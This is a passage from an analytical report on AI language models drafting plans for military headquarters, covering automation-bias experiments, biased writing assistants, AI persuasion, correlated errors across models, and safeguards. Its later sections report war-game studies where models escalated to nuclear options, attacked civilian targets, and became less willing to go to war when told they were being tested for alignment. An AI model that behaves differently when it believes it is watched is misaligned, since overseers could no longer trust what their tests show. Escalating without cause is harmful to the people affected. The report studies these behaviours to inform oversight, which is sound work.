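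The drop scattered the paratroopers badly, and the two divisions lost about 2,500 men killed, wounded or missing on the first day, less than a fifth of those who jumped. The Germans shot down only a few per cent of the transport aircraft. Leigh-Mallory told Eisenhower he was glad to have been wrong. If Eisenhower had taken the advice, the Allies would probably have landed on a narrower front and taken longer to reach the port of Cherbourg. Historians disagree about how much the scattered paratroopers contributed to the easy landing at Utah and whether Leigh-Mallory's fears were unreasonable given what he knew.

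This case supports the optimists. Eisenhower overruled Leigh-Mallory on Leigh-Mallory's own subject, and the advice he rejected was a "no", the kind Betts found hardest to resist. But Leigh-Mallory had stated his objection openly and given a number for it, and Eisenhower had a second source in Bradley, so he knew what he was deciding, even though the decision was hard. The Kaiser, by contrast, had nobody in the room to tell him what the railway section thought it could do.

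### Careers, faces and superiors

Moltke, Hentsch and Leigh-Mallory each made their case in person to people who could argue back. That helped Eisenhower, who could judge Leigh-Mallory as well as his forecast. It didn't help Kuhl much, because he couldn't learn what was happening to the Second Army by arguing with Hentsch. Questioning an adviser in person is a good way to find out how sure he is, but checking whether he is right requires another source.

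The advisers also had something to lose. Moltke lost his post within a week of the retreat. Three years later, Hentsch had to account for his actions on one afternoon, and Leigh-Mallory's forecast was in writing under his name. Such consequences come too late to save the decision that led to them, but an officer who expects them has a reason to be careful with the next one. Leaders can also choose whom they listen to. *The Role of Advisors* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) describes how leaders design their decision-making processes to regulate advisers' influence.

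Careers can also make advice worse. People with a future to protect may tell the boss what he or she wants to hear, or pad a list of options to get their own way. Jost (2024) argues in *Bureaucracies at War* that the institutions that give a leader the best information also give officials the power to punish that leader, so some leaders choose to know less. A language model has no career at stake, so any pressure to be careful with something like the tractor tracks must come through the people who supply, run and check it.

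Human staffs have sometimes held real authority, at least briefly, and the precedent is less reassuring than optimists suggest. But these four famous episodes are a poor guide to how it usually happens. Historians know about them because somebody refused to sign, drove between headquarters, talked to a newspaper or wrote a letter. An officer who drops a report because he thinks it's a mistake leaves no record, and the exercise studies suggest that this kind of filtering is far more common.

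## Do people check what a machine drafts for them?

People check a machine's work unevenly. In experiments, some follow advice that a careful look would show to be wrong, while others ignore advice that would have helped. People are especially bad at noticing when a writing tool favours one side. Almost all of this evidence comes from students, doctors and online volunteers. Nobody seems to have published an experiment measuring how often serving officers follow a language model's mistaken advice.

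### Friend or foe

The closest military experiments involve a much simpler task than planning. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. An adviser then gave its opinion, and the person could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomly varied whether its advice was right.

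People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after receiving its input. The chance was 25 per cent for people who knew a little more and 16 per cent for those who knew the most. Slight familiarity with AI seems to make people more likely to follow it than no familiarity. Many defence staff may now be only slightly familiar with AI, since GenAI.mil opened only in December 2025.

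These percentages include changes that corrected a mistake, so they measure reliance rather than error. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin separated the two in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. When the AI was wrong about one of the easier aircraft, a cadet had about an 8 per cent chance of switching to its answer, against 18 per cent for a civilian. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but the description made almost no difference to the civilians.

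This is good evidence for the optimists, though it doesn't show that military training made the difference. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by following an adviser. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but a score out of five is a rough measure of skill.

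Experienced crews using real weapons have both relied too heavily on automated systems and wrongly rejected their output. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to an organisation that relied on automatic settings by default. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

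*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares how the Army ran Patriot with how the Navy ran Aegis. It concludes that doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into a unit or reduce it, and that accidents remain possible either way. CSET's study of airliners adds that a system's interface design contributes to the bias even among highly trained pilots. The cadets' good result may therefore be weak evidence about officers who learn on a different tool, or who work in a headquarters that expects them to approve drafts quickly.

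Doctors are in some ways a better comparison for staff officers than people sorting aircraft, because doctors weigh a whole case. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases and X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. An ordinary AI model raised that by about 3 points, but one that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by about 11. When the biased model also showed which parts of the X-ray it had used, accuracy was still about 9 points lower than with no AI. The clinicians missed many of the machine's errors even though they were working in their own field.

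### Writing with a slanted assistant

A staff officer who writes with a model may take on its opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. It was based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and the researchers had set it to argue for one side without telling the participants.

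People whose assistant favoured social media were twice as likely to argue that it was good for society as people who wrote alone. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. The effect on opinions was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but few people recognised that the assistant had caused it. Only 10 per cent of those who already agreed with the assistant noticed that it was unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it.

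Laziness explains only part of this. On average, people wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggested text. Those who spent four to six minutes on the post were still affected, though less than those who rushed.

The same laboratory later ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total, reported in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025). They found that suggestions during writing changed people's views more than similar suggestions presented as ordinary text. The shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, and it appeared even among the roughly 30 per cent of people who accepted no suggestions. The team also warned people about the bias, before or after they wrote, but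 Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped."

If a planner writes an estimate with an assistant that keeps suggesting a defence at the bridges, he might come to favour one and honestly recommend it to the colonel as his own idea. The colonel would learn nothing about the software by questioning him. But the experiments probably exaggerate this danger. The researchers deliberately gave the assistant a strong slant, and in the first study 86 per cent of the full sentences it suggested took the intended side. People may also give up a loose opinion about social media more easily than a professional judgement about ground they have studied.

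Drafting help can also mislead readers. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports a study in which 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about politics with and without help from an AI model. The help distorted readers' impressions of what the writers thought. In an operations order, the commander's intent would be the text most at risk. If a colonel asked a model only to tidy that paragraph, her battalions could still read a slightly different aim into it.

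### What the draft leaves out

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of automation bias. A person makes an error of commission by following a machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission by failing to act because the machine gave no alert. If a model left the tractor tracks out of an intelligence summary and nobody noticed, that would be an error of omission. Kahn and colleagues could measure only errors of commission with their cadets, because the adviser in their test always gave advice first when there was something to correct.

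The classic test of omissions is *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator. Some had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These students did worse overall than those without the aid, and they tended to miss events it did not flag, even though the instruments in front of them showed what was happening.

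The colonel at the river had a harder job than those students because she had no instruments to check. The only record of the tracks was a report she had not seen. No published experiment seems to have tested whether staff officers notice when a machine's summary leaves out something important.

Studies of search engines show that the choice and order of information can change people's views. In one experiment in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, people searched for information on whether sexual orientation is inborn or chosen, and the researchers slanted the results towards one answer. The number of people choosing that answer rose from 135 to 159, about 18 per cent. They could still open whichever pages they liked. Someone who reads a summary doesn't see the rejected material, so the effect might be larger, but nobody has shown that for military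 summaries.

### Deciding before looking

One possible protection is for people to form their own view before they see the machine's. Ujué Agudo and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024). Volunteers judged defendants in invented criminal cases with support from what they believed was an AI system. They were less accurate when the support was wrong, particularly if they saw it before giving their own judgement.

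Answering before seeing the machine's answer helps, then, but it isn't complete protection. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces was more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI that the researchers had biased. They almost never changed their answer when the AI agreed with them, but they changed it 33 per cent of the time when it disagreed. They did so even though they had committed to an answer only moments before, on a question that people are used to judging.

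Every participant in that part of the study answered before seeing the AI's answer, so it can't show how much worse they would have done if they had seen the AI's answer first. The study also found that working with the biased AI made people's own judgements more biased. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports a related effect in a simulated medical task, where people who had worked with a biased system kept making its type of error after they stopped using it. A planner who has used the same tool for a year may therefore repeat some of its biases in the plans he makes by hand.

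Colonel Bell's officers at Fort Polk made their plan before a model wrote it up, but AI had already helped produce their picture of the enemy. To form its own judgment first, an intelligence section would have to read reports before the software sorted them, and reports reached that brigade too fast for people to read more than a few that way.

### When the model is trying to persuade

People don't normally instruct a drafting model to win an argument, but somebody could, and there is now strong evidence of what models can then do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 members of the public. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI or a human, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again.

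The AI models moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI also beat professional fundraisers, by 5.9 points. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the fundraisers' company had worked for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a fundraiser by about 7 pence.

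The AI's advantage apparently came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had since practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People could hardly tell the difference, and whether they suspected the AI or human of making things up had almost no connection with how often it made false claims.

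The AI's influence also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, among the people whom the team could reach again. That matters for elections but helps little when a commander has to approve a plan the same day. The volume of text matters more for her. A slide with five lines gives a model little room to persuade, but an officer who questions the model at length gets a fast, dense stream of claims, some of which he can't check. In the policy debates, the AI's lead over humans was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, though it didn't disappear.

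The participants were volunteers with no responsibility for the policies, and the systems they talked to had no task except to persuade them. The study is good evidence that someone could use a model to steer a reader, but weak evidence about how ordinary drafts affect readers.

### Good advice that people ignore

In other experiments, people trusted machines too little. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey demonstrated it in 2015. People who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even if they had also watched it do better than a human. Similarly, a colonel who finds one invented phase line in a draft might ignore its correct warning that the guns will run out of ammunition.

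Trained professionals do this with language models too, or at least fail to benefit from them. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose and let half of them use GPT-4 along with their usual references. Those with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model may have disbelieved its good answers, or not known how to ask for them.

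Kahn and colleagues report what looks like much more aversion than bias among their cadets, who followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and failed to follow right advice in 44.4 per cent, almost the same as the civilians' 45.1 per cent. The second pair of figures is probably misleading. The cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, close to the total of about 524 in which a cadet should have received any AI advice on an easier aircraft, so it seems to include cadets who were right from the start and had nothing to change. West Point's training doesn't seem to have made cadets more willing to accept good advice, but we can't conclude from these figures that they refused it nearly half the time.

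The cadets' attitudes do suggest caution. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the civilians clearly leaned towards agreeing. A bad draft would be less likely to sway a commander with the cadets' attitude, but she would also lose much of the benefit of a good one.

### Volunteers and colonels

A brigade commander has about twenty years of experience, a staff who can argue with the draft, soldiers who may die if she gets it wrong, and hours rather than seconds to decide. These should make her check more carefully than the volunteers, who had none of them.

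But the officer will be tired, and she can't judge a plan by looking at a picture of a wing, as people did in the experiments. The adviser in those experiments was also wrong much of the time, whereas a useful staff tool would be wrong only occasionally. Its errors may be harder to catch, because a headquarters that has had forty good drafts in a row has less reason to read the next one closely. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

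The few episodes from military exercises are mixed. At the Army War College, a player defended a faulty plan because the machine had approved it, while section chiefs at Fort Polk caught invented control measures. Nobody in either place counted the errors that people missed. The experiments can show which mistakes people tend to make and some of the conditions that make them worse, but we can't use them to estimate how often people in a real headquarters would make those mistakes. For example, an 8 per cent chance that a cadet will accept a bad answer about an aircraft is very weak evidence of how likely a colonel is to accept a bad plan.

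### Why a finished draft is harder to check

War on the Rocks argues that reviewing a polished recommendation is a different mental task from building one. A planner who builds a plan has to read the reports, decide which to believe, and try ideas that don't work. By the end he knows where the plan is weak because he knows where he had to guess. A reviewer sees only the finished plan, in which the guesses look the same as the facts.

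In the river case, the intelligence officer left the tractor tracks out of his summary, but he had read the report that mentioned them, so the right question from the colonel might have reminded him. If a model had written the summary and he had only reviewed it, he would not have known about the tracks, and nobody could have usefully answered her question without going back to the reports.

Reading the brigade's two hundred reports at one minute each would take three hours and twenty minutes, out of a little under five hours for all of mission analysis. If the officer read a random twenty instead, he would have a one in ten chance of finding the report about the tracks. Checking the summary's sentences against their sources would be much quicker and would catch invented details, but it would miss any report the summary left out.

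The way a person writes a draft usually gives a reviewer some help in finding its weak points. A captain who is unsure tends to write vaguely or leave a gap, and an experienced executive officer learns to check those places. Language models write just as fluently when they lack good grounds, so that clue is mostly missing. War on the Rocks expects better models to make this worse, since more coherent prose can hide a weak assumption better.

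Asking the machine for an explanation may not help much either. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people made decisions with an AI model's recommendations, and some also received a language model's written analysis of the case. Whether the analysis came all at once or in stages, it didn't significantly change how accurate their decisions were or how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

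## What changes when one model drafts for many headquarters?

The intelligence officer at the river could mislead one brigade, but if one language model writes the summaries for every brigade in an army, any recurring flaw in its writing will appear in all the summaries. That could matter even if the model influences each commander only a little.

### Ten headquarters

Suppose each of ten headquarters has a 10 per cent chance of adopting a slanted plan, such as one that puts too many troops close to a river. On average, one of the ten will adopt such a plan. If their staffs make mistakes independently, all ten will avoid one about 35 per cent of the time. Five or more will adopt such a plan about 0.16 per cent of the time, or roughly once in 600 operations.

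If all ten headquarters rely on the same model, and a flaw in it slants either all of their plans or none, the average is still one slanted plan per operation. But in 90 per cent of operations no headquarters adopts a slanted plan, and in the other 10 per cent all ten do.

If the ten headquarters fight separate battles and their losses simply add up, the average loss is the same whether their plans fail together or separately. But neighbouring brigades usually depend on one another. A corps with one brigade in reserve can rescue one brigade in trouble, but not ten of them. An enemy who discovered a flaw in the shared model could also exploit it along the whole front. However, engineers could fix the model once for everybody, while ten human staffs with the same bad habit would each need correcting.

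A shared tool can make a group worse off even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for two firms that hire from the same list of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own judgement or a shared algorithm, and the firms hire in random order. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second may have to take the algorithm's second choice. Using its own judgement, it would sometimes find a good candidate whom the algorithm had ranked low. Under fairly general conditions, at some level of accuracy, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two would hire better people if both used their own judgement. A nearly perfect algorithm would still be best for everyone.

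Brigades compete for roads, bridging equipment and air support, much as the firms compete for hires. If one model ranks the same road best for two brigades, both will ask for it and one will have to go another way. Unlike the firms, the brigades have a division above them that can share out the roads. The theorem is therefore a reason not to judge a planning tool only by how well it serves one headquarters, but it doesn't show that an army would be worse off if its headquarters shared a tool.

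### A thousand decisions

A model could also change many decisions without causing a disaster. Suppose commanders across an army choose 1,000 times a year between defending well forward and keeping a larger reserve, and would defend forward half the time without the model. If the model's drafts raise that share to 55 per cent, about 50 decisions a year change. For comparison, the slanted writing assistant in the social media experiment moved people's stated opinions by ten points.

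None of the 50 would look odd, because commanders would have defended forward in 500 cases anyway, often for good reasons. A headquarters that makes 20 of these decisions a year would defend forward 11 times instead of 10, and chance alone typically moves that number by about two. Someone with every headquarters' records would have a much better chance of noticing the increase.

A model could have this kind of influence even if its drafts varied a great deal, as long as they leaned slightly one way on average. That lean would change 50 decisions, while a human staff officer with the same lean would affect only one a year, in one headquarters. The changes wouldn't necessarily be for the worse, since commanders might have been defending forward too rarely before.

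### Round the loop

Headquarters at different levels also depend on one another's paperwork. A brigade plans from its division's order, and the division's picture of the enemy comes partly from the brigade's reports. A model could work at both headquarters. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) considers using models both to write situation reports and to summarise operational reports. In the paper's trial, Microsoft's Copilot summarised a handbook and a mission report well.

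At the river, the loop might begin with the division's model writing in the intelligence annex that the enemy will probably have to use the two bridges. The brigade's staff gives the same model the order and the brigade's two hundred patrol reports. The report of tractor tracks at the bend conflicts with the annex, and the model leaves it out of the summary. That evening the model writes in the brigade's draft report to the division that there is no sign of a crossing anywhere except the bridges. The division's model then treats this as a report from the unit on the spot and drops the word "probably" from its next summary. The division sends its drone to watch the bridges instead of the bend, so the next day it has even less evidence that could correct the mistake.

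Officers can also become overconfident by counting repeated reports as independent evidence. Suppose the division's officers start out 60 per cent sure that the enemy can't cross at the bend, and think the brigade's report is three times as likely if the enemy can't cross as if it can. If the report is independent evidence, they should now be 82 per cent sure, and a second the next evening should raise that to 93 per cent. But if both reports only repeat the annex, the officers should still be 60 per cent sure.

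Human staffs can make the same mistake, which intelligence officers call circular reporting. But with people at both levels, there is some chance that the brigade's officer will doubt the annex. Using a different model at each level might restore some of that chance, but perhaps less than one would hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model to mark other models' answers to exam questions. It passed wrong answers that matched its own and failed right answers to questions it had got wrong. Similarly, if the brigade's model did report the tracks, a division's model that had reached the opposite conclusion might flag them as an error.

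Nobody seems to have tested this loop in a military headquarters. The nearest evidence comes from long exchanges with models, where small early errors can grow in later turns, according to research cited in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025). The loop is also easy to break, either by one analyst at the division opening the original patrol report or by a phone call from the battalion that sent the patrol.

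### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Different models often make the same mistakes, at least on exams. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually more options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company tended to have more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

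Forecasting is closer to what an intelligence section does. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

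Those numbers probably overstate the gap. Spiro measures an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event pushes everybody's error in the same direction. Two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered 50 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors. The human range also comes from earlier research on different questions.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a group loses when its members share errors. Ten copies of a small Llama model bet against one another on questions about common misconceptions, and the correlation between their errors was 0.70. N advisers whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so the ten copies were worth about 1.4. Forty copies were worth hardly any more. Across four families of models, the correlation between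 families was 0.40, which would make ten advisers worth about 2.2.

Much of the similarity came from a stage of training in which developers show a model pairs of answers and reward the one people prefer. In one model family, this stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75 in the largest version tested. It also raised accuracy from 68 to 78 per cent, so an individual user would still want the model with this training, despite the greater similarity.

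The table applies these correlations to the ten headquarters, assuming the simplest kind of sharing. At a correlation of 0.4, for example, 40 per cent of the time one common cause determines whether all ten plans are slanted or none are. The rest of the time, each plan is slanted or not independently of the others. In every row, an average of one plan in the ten is slanted.

| Correlation | Where the figure comes from | No slanted plans | Five or more |
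|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully independent staffs | 35% | 0.16% |
| 0.2 | Human forecasters, middle of the range in Spiro | 46% | 2.1% |
| 0.4 | Different model families, Begin and colleagues | 57% | 4.1% |
| 0.7 | Copies of one model, Begin and colleagues | 73% | 7.0% |
| 1 | One fully shared cause | 90% | 10% |

Human staffs probably don't belong in the top row, because their officers attend the same colleges and read the same manuals. If the second row is about right for them, moving to copies of one model would make a widespread failure roughly three times as likely, a much smaller increase than from 0.16 to 10 per cent. These comparisons are rough because the questions about misconceptions may have exaggerated the models' similarity, and nobody has measured the correlation between military staffs.

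Jo, Garg and Raghavan, some of whom helped start this research, present the most serious challenge to it in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026). They point out that two models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. When they allowed for difficulty in much the same exam data, the unexplained agreement between models shrank sharply, and some of it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from which questions the models got wrong, so a blind spot common to every model would look like a hard question. When they included only OpenAI's models, the similarity between them almost vanished, and it reappeared as they added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues can't tell whether the models fail together because the questions are hard or because the models share blind spots.

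An army needs to know whether human staffs would have failed on the same river crossing as all the models, but it may not need to know why the models failed. If human staffs would have failed too, replacing them with a model adds no new danger. These experiments don't show whether they would have, because none tested models and staff officers on the same military problem.

### What models choose in a crisis

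Many military choices have no correct answer, so researchers have also looked for tendencies that models share. In an early study from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models act for eight countries through a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. All five models were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Developers have since released much newer models, so this result is now mostly of historical interest.

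Drinkall adapted that simulation to study targeting. In each of 90 runs, one model played all six countries in an air war. Llama 3.1 attacked purely civilian targets such as hospitals about 3.5 times per run, GPT-4o 1.5 times and Gemini 2.5 0.9 times, though only the difference between Llama and Gemini was statistically reliable. The models differed much less on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as railway stations and power plants, which they attacked between 15 and 17 times per run. If real drafts followed the same pattern, the official who picked one model for every headquarters would have a large effect on attacks on purely civilian targets but little effect on attacks on targets with both uses.

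In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Their styles differed sharply. GPT-5.2 was passive in games without a deadline and lost all of them, but it escalated when time was short and won three-quarters of the games with a deadline. Yet none of the three models chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing. The most accommodating choice they made, a return to the starting position, accounted for about 7 per cent of their actions. Each game had a winner, which may have discouraged concessions, and 21 games is a small sample. Still, a headquarters that compared drafts from all three models might not notice that none of them included a concession.

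A study of a larger, newer set of models also found some shared priorities. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models from 13 developers to imagine leading a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. For 17 of the models, the probability of success affected the answers more than civilian deaths, military deaths, cost or public support did. Chupilkin then added one sentence telling the models they were being tested for alignment with human values. All 20 became less willing to go to war, and their average rating fell from about 21 points to 7.

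Rivera, Drinkall, Payne and Chupilkin had models play leaders who make the decision themselves. A model could behave differently when it drafts options for somebody else. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, come closer to testing advice. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, they asked eight models to recommend what a state should do in 151 scenarios. The models almost always advised states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. In crises between states, however, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

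The same model often changed its advice when asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This inconsistency is alarming for a single headquarters, but it makes ten headquarters using the same model less likely to all make the same mistake at once. The model can still favour some options on average, which is enough to change 50 decisions in 1,000.

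Even this experiment does not show how much a model's leanings would influence a commander. The researchers wrote the options, the models picked from them, and no human read the advice. The experiment does provide good evidence that models lean in particular directions.

### Different tools and different commanders

Headquarters planning the same campaign may use the same model even when they have several to choose from. GenAI.mil already offers models from several vendors, and Drinkall lists US defence contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, among others. Using different models does help. In the table, going from copies of one model to different families cuts the chance of five or more slanted plans from 7.0 to 4.1 per cent. But Thunderforge, the planning project that started with two large commands, is meant to expand to all of them, and headquarters that exchange orders have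 good reason to want the same software.

Local conditions should also make one model's drafts less alike. A brigade in a desert and a brigade on a river give a model different reports and ask it different questions. In the experiment by Jensen and colleagues, models recommended nuclear options about 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Different instructions can also make copies of one model less alike. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Assigning roles worked nearly as well as adding a second family of models and is much cheaper.

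*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. An army could therefore choose models partly because they disagree. But this kind of variety protects best against mistakes limited to particular places, such as omitting a bend in a river. It protects less against a general habit, such as trusting maps over patrols, which could do harm wherever a headquarters has both.

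**Commanders differ too.** Suppose a shared flaw slants every draft in 10 per cent of operations, and each of ten commanders independently has an even chance of rejecting a slanted draft. All ten will adopt slanted drafts in only about one in 10,000 operations, but five or more will do so in about 6 per cent. Independent commanders therefore almost eliminate total failure, but not widespread failure. Both would be rarer if each commander rejected more than half of the slanted drafts, and total failure would be more common if they all missed the same ones.

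There is some evidence that skilled people don't simply absorb a model's errors. Spiro looked at 179 questions that were open on a forecasting website before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but this could be because they were also moving towards the truth. The test was too small to rule out a modest influence, and these forecasters were considerably more accurate than the models. A tired staff working in an unfamiliar field might be easier to influence.

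A model can favour forward defences in ten headquarters without pursuing a common purpose across them, and sometimes a forward defence will be the right choice. Its bias doesn't make it argue harder for one in the seventh headquarters because the first six refused, or save its most slanted draft for the most important battle. A person trying to steer the same ten commanders could do both deliberately, and would be more dangerous.

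Headquarters that share a model may also share its standing instructions, and anyone who can edit those instructions can easily change every draft. Using several vendors might not prevent this, since when Chupilkin tested 20 models, one added sentence shifted all of them in the same direction.

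## What would keep the commander's choice real?

Most of the proposed safeguards would give the commander something independent of the AI's draft, such as a plan of her own or an officer who has read the original reports. Officers and researchers recommend them mainly from experience, and the closest thing to a field trial is one brigade's account of its own exercise. The safeguards' drawbacks are easier to estimate than their benefits.

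### A concept before a draft

The commander and her planners can work out the main idea of a plan before anyone asks a model for one. Colonel Bell's brigade did this at Fort Polk. Three captains from the brigade, writing for the Modern War Institute, call this practice the most important finding of the exercise, though they had no comparison brigade that started with a model's plan. Experiments in which people answered before seeing a machine's answer suggest that this order partly protects the commander's choice.

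At the river, this would take the colonel and two planners perhaps an hour at the map. They would spend that hour in ordinary planning too, but it gives up some of the time the model could have saved. It also won't help if a machine has already filtered their information about the enemy. Officers tend to choose the first option they develop, so the colonel might stick with her own sketch when the model offers something better.

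A unit can also list what a model may not write. The captains want brigades to put these limits, including the one on the commander's intent, into their standing procedures before operations test them. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, similarly argues that constraints work better when built into command workflows than when left to occasional outside reviews.

The rule adds almost no work, but it is hard to enforce. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a CSET report, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) suggest the Navy's Close-in Weapons System as a precedent. This gun can fire on its own, but crews may switch on that setting only under strict conditions. An inspector can check the gun's switch, but would struggle to tell whether a captain had asked a chatbot for ideas and retyped the best one. The captain might even honestly think of the plan as his. The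 rule should work best for the intent, which the colonel can write herself.

### Signatures and sources

A headquarters can name one officer to validate each kind of product, such as the intelligence officer for the enemy summary and the supply officer for the ammunition estimate. The captains also want version control and a single authoritative copy of each document. They claim that a brigade that adopts AI without these measures is worse off than one that doesn't adopt it at all. Their account includes no test of that claim, but version control is sensible because a model can rewrite an annex in a minute and leave two battalions working from different copies.

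In the U.S. Army's *1st Armored Division employs AI to sharpen combat edge*, an operations officer describes a looser form of review, in which people refine every product before it reaches commanders. He doesn't say how many errors they find. A named validator knows they will be held responsible for mistakes but still needs time to look for them, and an officer with thirty products to sign may stop reading them.

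A proposal on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, aims to slow that slide in targeting. An operator would read out the recommendation, the model's name, its confidence score and a flag showing the data's source, and the commander would have to acknowledge each item by name. Above a set level of risk, a second officer would have to agree. The proposal is a draft for units to try, and its author reports no trials. Reading the items aloud makes it harder to overlook a warning flag, though a tired crew can recite a checklist without thinking.

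Validators could work faster if every sentence in a summary linked to the report behind it, but they would still have to open the links. An Army doctrine writer told Task & Purpose that the most common fabrication he sees is an invented source, such as a 1994 article by a Colonel Jones that doesn't exist. Software could restrict links to real files, but a real report may not support the sentence that cites it. The records should also show which files the software retrieved, rather than the model's account of its reasons. Probasco and colleagues warn that made-up justifications can lead people to accept more bad advice.

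A list of the reports a summary didn't use could reveal omissions that its links can't. If the river summary drew on 30 of the 200 reports, an officer could skim the other 170 at ten seconds each in just under half an hour, and might well notice a report of tractor tracks entering a river. But at the rate reports reached the brigade at Fort Polk, skimming them all would take about seven hours a day. A headquarters that busy would have to sample them or search for key words, and the choice of key words would be another filter.

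### A second plan and a hostile reader

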